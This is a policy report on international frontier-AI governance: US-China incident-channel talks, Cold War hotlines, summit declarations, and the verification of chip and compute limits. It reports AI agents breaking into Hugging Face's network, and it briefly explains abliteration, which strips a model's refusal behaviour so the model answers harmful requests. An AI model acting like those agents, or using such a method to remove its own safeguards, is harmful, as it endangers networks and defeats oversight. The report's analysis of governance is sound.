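Reporting rules did little to reveal the break-ins. California decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below its reporting threshold, and the EU learned of it from a blog post. It might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code, which would require a report within five days, but the AI Act's exemption for research before a model goes on the market may remove that duty. The EU's rules had more effect afterwards, when the AI Office questioned the companies.

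The victim needed help much sooner than any regulator needed a report. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that the safeguards of closed American models blocked his team when it tried to use the models for defence. The team used an open model from China instead, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The laws in the table cover reporting to regulators and largely leave it to the developer to warn the victim. If the victim is in another country, that country's government may also have to work out whether the incident is an accident or an attack.

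### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included the agreement in its written statement.

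Official talks on AI then lapsed for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) considers this gap remarkable given the pace of the technology. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, writes that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Lim and Kok say the idea was discussed there but not formalised. Few details had emerged by July, when *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported on an event with former American officials. One of them, Jeannette Chu, valued talks as a way to learn about China's successes and failures in AI, including vulnerabilities that the United States might exploit. Some Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race (Asia Times, 2026).

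On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The United States proposed the channel in talks led by economic officials, alongside tariffs, although it is meant to prevent a security crisis.

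Four days later, Trump received Xi at the White House. That morning, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Yet the summit produced an agreement on a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House's fact sheet did not define "incident".

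Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described the channel as a direct way for the countries to alert each other to serious incidents. China's September summary, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), mentions the channel but not the exchange of testing methods.

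### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Their governments' accounts of the autumn's talks overlap on the dialogue and the channel but differ on much else:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| **Next exchange, as promised in September** | By November | In November |
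| **Global rules** | Dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" | The UN should be at the centre of global AI governance |
| **AI safety at Shenzhen** | Trump: the two leaders agreed to set joint safety rules | Xi: the two countries should coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control |
| **Military decisions at Shenzhen** | Bessent: humans must always be involved | No mention |

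Stan quotes the line about global governance from Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. On 28 September, China's foreign ministry said that it preferred the UN and was ready to keep talking to Washington. In its report on the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua presents the call to keep AI under human control as Xi's own, not as an agreement between the two leaders. Xinhua also reports that Trump proposed more cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on joint safety rules, but the Russian state agency Sputnik relayed no details.

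The evidence for the military understanding is what Bessent told CNBC on 20 November, and no written statement from the talks mentions it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might leave thousands of such choices to machines once a commander had approved the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The Lima agreement covered only nuclear weapons, but it was clearer and in writing.

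It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session, and Xinhua's report on Shenzhen mentions neither the session nor the channel. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

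### What the channel still lacks

Nobody has said publicly which incidents the channel is for. The September agreement left this open, and two weeks before Shenzhen would have been a good time to settle it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the kind of notice each side would owe the other was also unclear. In November, EconoTimes added that the channel's staffing and the duties that follow an alert were unknown too.

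The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the reporting threshold is hard to set. American AI agents attacked a company that was not Chinese, and people stopped them. A rule limited to incidents that threaten the other country's security would probably have excluded this attack. China would still have had good reason to want a warning, because the same agents might have reached a Chinese network next. A lower threshold would cover such cases, but it would also produce many more alerts, each of which could reveal a weakness.

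The channel needs staff at all hours because an alert is useless if it sits unread overnight. The person who receives it has to be able to reach technical experts and senior officials. Beijing also has to know that when the Treasury, which has led the American side of the talks, sends a warning, it speaks for the Pentagon as well. Duties after an alert might include preserving the model's logs, stopping the agents, answering questions and refraining from retaliation for a set time.

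*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists most of these gaps. It proposed that the November talks first define "major risk" and serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a country failed to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations had told the account that time was too short to settle specifics in September. The commentary is not an official position, but it suggests that some people close to the Chinese side want a channel with real obligations.

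The US government would find such obligations hard to meet. If China wanted a warning within 24 hours, an American developer would have to inform the US government even sooner, which no federal law requires. California's 15-day reporting deadline is far too long for an agent that can move across a network in hours. Lim and Kok note that the plan lacks private-sector involvement. A federal reporting requirement would fill part of that gap, as would a commitment from the main developers to call a named office immediately.

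### What older hotlines teach

The hotline between Washington and Moscow shows how much a warning channel depends on practical details. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up a direct link in June 1963. It carried text rather than speech, which reduced the risk of mistranslation, and operators tested it every hour. The agreement specified the equipment and the routes, and made each government responsible for getting messages promptly to its leader.

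The leaders first used the link in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on what they had to report until 1971. Each then promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war, and to try to make the weapon harmless. In 1987 they added centres, staffed around the clock, that exchanged routine notifications as well as urgent ones. A channel can therefore start with large gaps and still become useful, though these two countries had years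 to fill them.

Hotlines with China have a worse record. China and the United States agreed to a line between their presidents in 1998, but American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. American diplomats again struggled to get through in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

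Equipment was not the main problem in these cases. Chinese officials may be unwilling to speak before the leadership has settled its position, and they can refuse to answer as a protest. Some in Beijing also think that crisis lines encourage American forces to operate close to China by making it safer to do so. An AI channel could have the same problems. For example, a Chinese official who learned that a Chinese model had attacked an American port might well wait for instructions before admitting it.

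The September summit produced a separate promise to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible". If the two armed forces sign it, the memorandum could help with an AI incident that looks like the start of a war.

### Whether a warning would be believed

Supporters of the AI channel think it can work without much trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires only that both sides acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. Sun thinks named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help each side establish the other's intentions early in a crisis. EconoTimes cites a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article by Christopher LaRoche, who worries that, without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, thinks the channel could also set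 a precedent for other countries.

Some doubt that governments would use the channel. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agrees that it could build confidence but expects it to do little to reduce competition between companies. An honest report also gives a rival valuable intelligence by revealing what a model can do and which safeguards failed. Remarks like Chu's about exploiting Chinese vulnerabilities would make Beijing hesitate. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even these.

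The channel could also help an attacker who wanted to lie. Suppose Chinese AI agents disrupt an American port, and Washington thinks there is a 70% chance that it was an accident. Beijing calls to say that it was. If Beijing would make that call after 90% of accidents and after a share q of deliberate attacks, the probability of an accident becomes

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × q).

If Beijing would lie after 90% of attacks, the probability that the incident was not an attack is still 70%, and Washington has learned nothing from the call. If Beijing would lie after only 20%, the probability rises to 91%. The value of a warning therefore depends on how likely a lie is to be caught. Logs that American experts could check would help, because they would make a false story harder to maintain.

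Silence carries information too. With the same figures and a 20% chance of lying, the absence of a call would reduce the probability of an accident from 70% to

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 23%.

A warning channel that people expect to work can be more dangerous than no channel if nobody answers. If Beijing were silent only because its officials were waiting for instructions, Washington could misread the silence and retaliate.

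Frequent use of the channel would reduce both problems. Hourly tests would show that someone is at the other end. Each side could also check the other's reports of minor incidents against what it already knew, which would build a record of honesty before a serious incident. The two countries would then have to report many events too minor to be national security matters, including some that the companies' own governments don't yet hear about.

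## Declarations, treaties and international bodies

The new warning channel involves only the United States and China, but dozens of other governments have tried to influence frontier AI through summits, treaties and new organisations. The main texts they have signed since 2023 are these:

| | Signatories | Notable absentees | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration**, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia | Recognises the risks of frontier AI and promises joint research |
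| **Seoul Ministerial Statement**, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Promises work on thresholds for severe risk |
| **Council of Europe Framework Convention**, September 2024 | Mostly European states, with the EU, US, Canada and Japan | China | Protects human rights where AI is used |
| **Paris summit statement**, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China and India | US, Britain | Calls for open, inclusive and safe AI |
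| **New Delhi Declaration**, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | | Promotes voluntary initiatives |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization agreement**, July 2026 | 29 countries, including China | US | Sets up an organisation in Shanghai |
| **Call for Control of Frontier AI Models**, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September | US, China | Asks for mandatory testing and a possible international institution |
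| **Paris Declaration**, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | US, China, Google, Meta | Promises shared evaluation, shutdown mechanisms and warnings |
| **San Francisco Declaration**, November 2026 | Ten governments, including the US | China | Coordinates protection of AI supply chains |

None of these texts appears to require the United States or China to test a frontier model before release. The Council of Europe's convention and the agreement on the Shanghai organisation are treaties. The others are political statements that no court can enforce, so a government that ignores one risks little beyond embarrassment.

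### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised research and further meetings but set no limits on any model. A smaller group of governments that did not include China also agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

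In a statement that China did not sign, ministers at the Seoul summit in May 2024 agreed to work towards shared thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer added safeguards. They were to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, had a much broader agenda, and its statement contained no such thresholds. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries signed, including China and India. Britain, which had started the series of summits, refused to sign because the text "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", BusinessCloud reports. The United States also refused. In a speech at the summit, quoted by the newsletter AINews, Vice President JD Vance said that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".

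The United States did endorse the New Delhi Declaration a year later, as did China, but it consisted of voluntary initiatives and gave frontier developers nothing specific to do. In New Delhi the same week, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the group, presented India's decision as a stand against economic coercion, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*.

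### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on AI with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Japan and Israel but not China. They opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Canada and Japan joined the first 11 signatories in February 2025, according to Alain Berset, the Council's secretary general.

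A signature alone does not bind a state to the treaty's duties. The Council of Europe convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three of the Council's member states, ratify it. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period, so a fifth ratification on 10 January would bring it into force on 1 May. The United States signed under President Biden, and his successor has no obligation to seek ratification.

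States that ratify the convention must make sure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks to these, and consider banning uses they judge incompatible with them. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply these duties or address the risks in another way. States can exempt activities that protect national security, and the convention does not cover most research on AI systems that are not yet in use.

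These exceptions made it easier for countries with very different laws to sign. They also mean the treaty would do little about a developer that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally.

### The United Nations and the American position

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, together with its scientific panel. The first Dialogue took place in July 2026. Any UN member can take part, so countries with no frontier developers can discuss a technology that may affect them as much as anyone. But the Dialogue covers only non-military AI and ends with a non-binding summary by its chairs.

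The UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state. It met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, two days after the Call for Control appeared, and heard from the head of Hugging Face about the break-in at the company. The Paris Declaration later listed the meeting among the efforts that had led toward cooperation, but cited no decision from it. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council could impose rules on frontier AI only if both agreed.

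The United States has repeatedly opposed international rules on AI. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Helberg has said the country must win the AI race and make American-led systems "the global default", according to a transcript from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. At home, the administration prefers to let companies police themselves. In late September 2026, AI executives signed an accord to do so after a White House meeting. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reports that it is only "morally binding".

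The American government cooperates internationally, for example through NAAIMES and its talks with China, but it objects to bodies in which other countries could make rules for American companies. It has some reason to worry, because in an assembly where every state has one vote, a majority with no frontier developers could impose rules that mainly burdened the United States, and China could try to win that majority over. But people in those countries are also exposed to the risks of AI, and without some international arrangement they have no say in how American companies manage those risks.

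### The Call for Control

Governments outside the two leading powers are trying to get such a say through the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The President of the Republic of Finland published it on 21 September 2026 with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then. Other leaders can still sign.

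The Call addresses its strongest demand, mandatory pre-deployment testing, to companies. Only governments can make testing compulsory, and the Call does not commit any signatory to pass such a law. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Most of the other signatories would need new legislation to impose a serious testing requirement, and it would work only if American and Chinese developers cared enough about access to those signatories' markets.

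The Call proposes a new international body that would convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, but it does not define the thresholds or say who would measure them. Two years earlier in Seoul, ministers had promised to work on much the same question.

### The Paris Declaration

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video on 9 November 2026. The declaration they produced has the advantage that companies signed it alongside governments. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine of each. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway,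 and omits the Japanese start-up Sakana AI.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face and four smaller companies signed Macron's Paris Call. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not. The American and Chinese governments did not sign either, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

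The declaration has no legal force, but some of its wording is much firmer than the rest:

| Commitment | What signatories commit or agree to do | What they only recognise or encourage |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation and risk management** | Establish a common framework; publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format; create a public repository | The repository "could" hold test methods and results; NAAIMES "can" help make results comparable |
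| **Responsibility** | Comply with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities; disclose models' capabilities, limits and known risks; be able to shut models down | Laws should clarify who is liable for large-scale damage; developers should monitor new capabilities and protect internal researchers |
| **Information sharing** | Share information and develop early warning systems; offer confidential channels to whistleblowers | Classify incidents in the same way; explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |

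The effect of promising "strict compliance" with national standards depends on what those standards are. In France or the Netherlands, developers already have to comply with the AI Act. Britain and the American federal government have no binding safety standard for frontier models, so the promise adds little there for now.

The wording on independent evaluation is weaker still. Developers commit to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives evaluators little access today could argue that it has kept its word by continuing to do so. Seven weeks earlier, the Call for Control had asked for mandatory testing and sufficient access.

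The shutdown promise is the most useful one because it also covers training and internal use, which many existing rules neglect. It applies only to operations the developer controls, so it does not cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. It also lets the developer decide when a shutdown is necessary. OpenAI may already satisfy the promise with the central halt system it built after its pause in September.

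In a separate sentence on open-weight models, developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique that finds the internal pattern associated with a model's refusals and removes it, so that the model answers harmful requests. They do not commit to preventing abliteration or to withholding any model's weights.

Governments promise whistleblowers more protection than many current laws provide. They say their channels should protect employees and others who have reasonable grounds to raise concerns about systemic risks. Taken literally, this promise would require the Dutch, French and Finnish governments to go beyond the EU's directive and protect people who report dangers that break no law.

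According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. In this respect it is a step back from the Seoul summit, where companies at least promised to set their own limits.

### Rival groupings

China has promoted a separate organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, and it will have its headquarters there. *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body guided by the UN Charter. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". The article mentions no duty to test models, report incidents or admit inspectors.

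The Chinese foreign ministry says the organisation reflects the wishes of the Global South and should help close the gap in access to AI. Many governments will find better access more attractive than more warnings about frontier models they do not have. An organisation that distributes technology and training could still become a place to discuss safety, but the other members might hesitate to criticise the country that supplies them.

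The American-led counterpart, Pax Silica, began in December 2025. By the following summer it had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean notes that critics call it unfocused, non-binding and centred on the United States, but thinks it is well placed to coordinate its members' policies.

Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Early reports, such as a *Financial Times* story relayed by InternetUA, counted nine because they left out Singapore. The signatories agreed to treat the security of AI supply chains as a shared responsibility and proposed five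 working groups on subjects such as industrial hubs and protecting technology.

The declaration covers more than chips. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reports that it defines critical infrastructure to include ports, energy and communications, and "sensitive technology" to include raw materials and manufacturing methods. But the signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding export restrictions against China. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, although some EU members feared the broad wording would limit their freedom to regulate technology.

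Money may give Pax Silica more influence than a declaration could. In March the State Department announced plans to provide $250 million for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It later offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million the government had committed or spent.

The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but Beijing clearly saw itself as the target. Its foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that excluding China will raise costs and deprive the signatories' companies of markets.

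Many governments belong to more than one group. At least eight of the 20 countries that first signed the Call for Control were also members of Pax Silica, judging by the list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call and the San Francisco Declaration, and both had signed the 2025 Paris statement alongside China. These countries can talk to both sides, but they risk losing investments and supplies if they press either too hard.

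Some signatories have leverage of their own. The Netherlands signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration, and the Dutch company ASML makes advanced machines for printing chips. In principle, the Dutch government could make access to these machines depend on safety commitments. So far, governments have used controls on this technology mainly to slow China down.

Britain is also trying to mediate. It signed both the Paris and San Francisco declarations, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. The G20 includes the United States and China, unlike the signatories of the Call or the Paris Declaration.

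### Whether declarations change behaviour

Some summits have had lasting results. The International AI Safety Report began at Bletchley. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) refers to the discussions on testing at Bletchley, and the network that grew out of the statement, now called NAAIMES, still runs joint exercises. The G7's Hiroshima process, the source of the OECD's questionnaire, has also lasted, and by October 2025 its Friends Group included 57 countries and one region, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

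These bodies had modest tasks, such as writing a report or comparing tests, and governments gave them staff. None of the bodies asked anyone to give up a competitive advantage. NAAIMES survived a change of American administration, though under a new name.

Promises of restraint have done worse. The Paris statement omitted the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul nine months earlier, and in September 2026 the Call for Control still referred to thresholds that nobody had defined. Several companies missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework by many months. The United States and China both acknowledged at Bletchley that frontier AI could be catastrophic, but developers in both countries have kept racing since.

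A declaration might still help if the two countries are in a stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to do so. Suppose that a country needs to think restraint by its rival more likely than not, and currently puts the chance at 40%. The rival then signs a declaration promising restraint. If it would certainly sign when it meant to hold back, but only half the time when it meant to race, the chance of restraint rises to

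0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 57%,

which is enough. But if a rival that meant to race would sign just as readily, the chance remains 40%. Since signing a vague declaration costs almost nothing, the second case is more realistic. A promise that was expensive to make, or easy to catch someone breaking, would be better evidence of a country's intentions.

A company that does what a declaration asks may have planned to do so anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, already had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit.

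The Seoul commitments at least had a deadline, so it was possible to count the companies that missed it. It will be easy to see whether the Paris Declaration's public repository of test results exists, but because the declaration has no deadline, its signatories can always say they are still working on it.

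## How a binding agreement on frontier AI could be verified

No treaty yet lets governments check whether their rivals are limiting frontier AI development, but researchers have drafted several agreements and studied how inspectors could verify them. Most drafts start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones. These chips are expensive, use a lot of power and come from a handful of suppliers, which makes them much easier to count than software or ideas.

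### Three designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would let developers continue as long as auditors find the risk acceptable. It also reviews plans for a joint international laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafts a much stricter agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

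| | Forbids | Permits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional treaty** | Continuing to develop a model above a compute threshold once national institutes judge its risk unacceptable | Development that passes the audits | The developer's government must impose the pause |
| **MIRI draft** | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations; further training of existing models above 10²³; research that advances towards superintelligence | Running existing models; small training runs; AI for particular uses, such as medicine | Sanctions first, then other action to disrupt the project |
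| **Joint AI Safety Laboratory** | Training above 10²³ operations outside the laboratory, and above 2.5 × 10²⁵ anywhere | Smaller models elsewhere | Member states would have to keep everyone else below the limit |

The conditional treaty would give national institutes a power that the British and American ones lack today. The institutes would set the compute threshold, periodically inspect a model's inner workings during development, and be able to order a pause. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. Scholefield and colleagues want the treaty to cover military models too, and think it must include the United States and China. They do not choose a threshold, and the proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The treaty also relies on tests that can miss a dangerous ability.

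The MIRI draft avoids this problem by limiting the scale of training regardless of test results. Its limit is so low that it would have banned DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because better algorithms will make models trained at that scale more capable. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The two countries would initially form the agreement's executive council, and each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and building up in stages.

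A joint laboratory would let countries develop the most powerful models together instead of racing. The Multinational AGI Consortium, another plan that Scholefield and colleagues review, would have a monopoly on training models with more than 10²⁴ operations. A third plan reserves models above a "tolerable" level of risk for the laboratory, but sets no numerical threshold. These plans would still need verification, because members would have to know that nobody was training such a model elsewhere. Scholefield and colleagues would apply their treaty's rules to an international laboratory too.

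### Counting the chips

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm both that a country's declared uses are accurately reported and within the rules, and that it has no large undeclared ones. The system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator needs only one gap.

Inspectors can track new chips because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines for printing the finest circuits. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Countries would update a register of their larger clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving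 chips. Inspectors would also have to monitor China's own emerging supply chain.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

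American export controls offer a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what purpose. Remote video inspections of data centres are relatively established, while audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide to customers are new. The paper suggests that experience with these methods could later support a treaty. The practice would be incomplete, though, because under a treaty the United States would have to accept the same checks on its own chips.

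A register reveals the amount and location of a country's computing power. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than the models, since a competitor cannot use it to build anything. An enemy could use it to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Finding and inspecting data centres

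Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission. A facility with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one study's sample, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection is mostly reliable down to about 10,000 H100s and much worse below that. They base this figure on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be difficult to hide.

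Inspectors can then visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Even the number of visits can become a political dispute. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026).

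Inspections would reveal how a data centre is laid out and protected, which would help a spy or saboteur. The MIRI draft would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices. It would also allow less physical access at sensitive sites, such as military ones, and rely more on automated checks there. But inspectors would then know less about the sites where a government had the most to hide.

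### Confirming what the chips are doing

Declared chips in a data centre could be used to run finished models for customers, which all three designs allow, or to train a forbidden model. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow connections can confine chips to the permitted use. The MIRI draft would add resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power meters. The operator would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors still could not determine. Inspectors could begin this monitoring with today's technology, but it would be expensive and would sometimes shut down legitimate work.

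Researchers hope to replace much of this with technical checks, including some that use the chips themselves. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced security features that restrict a chip to approved basic software, or let it process data that its owner cannot see. With better security, such chips could keep a signed record of their work. The UK's AI Security Institute has used some of these features in a trial of confidential tests with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could get past the current versions, and the MIRI draft assumes that dependable versions will take another two to five years.

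Inspectors could instead attach their own equipment to existing chips. Devices that both sides have examined would record the data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator had declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler version that records only the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This kind of monitoring provides evidence about how known chips are used but cannot reveal unknown ones.

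Another approach is to repeat part of a training run. The developer hands over the details of the run, and a computer that both sides trust reruns selected parts to check whether they produce the declared result. Power readings then help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Researchers still have to develop reliable tests for false declarations, and someone has to build the trusted computers.

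This kind of check comes closest to a company's most valuable secrets, because the inspectors' equipment has to process the model's weights, training data and code. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests in a sealed system that releases only a little information, such as "pass" or "fail". Both sides would have to trust that system, which is difficult if one country designed the chips inside it.

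Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that inspectors could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Its plan includes special hardware in each data centre and a separate, mutually verified data centre. Baker and colleagues are also optimistic about the long run, but warn that violators could probably defeat the technical checks until research advances substantially.

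### Checking research

Even when chips are limited, people can find ways to do more with fewer of them. The MIRI draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training methods that would run outside monitored data centres.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on such research. Counting chips would do little to verify a ban, because researchers developed about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Inspectors would have to monitor people and organisations instead. This is at least conceivable, because the number of researchers who matter at the frontier is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands.

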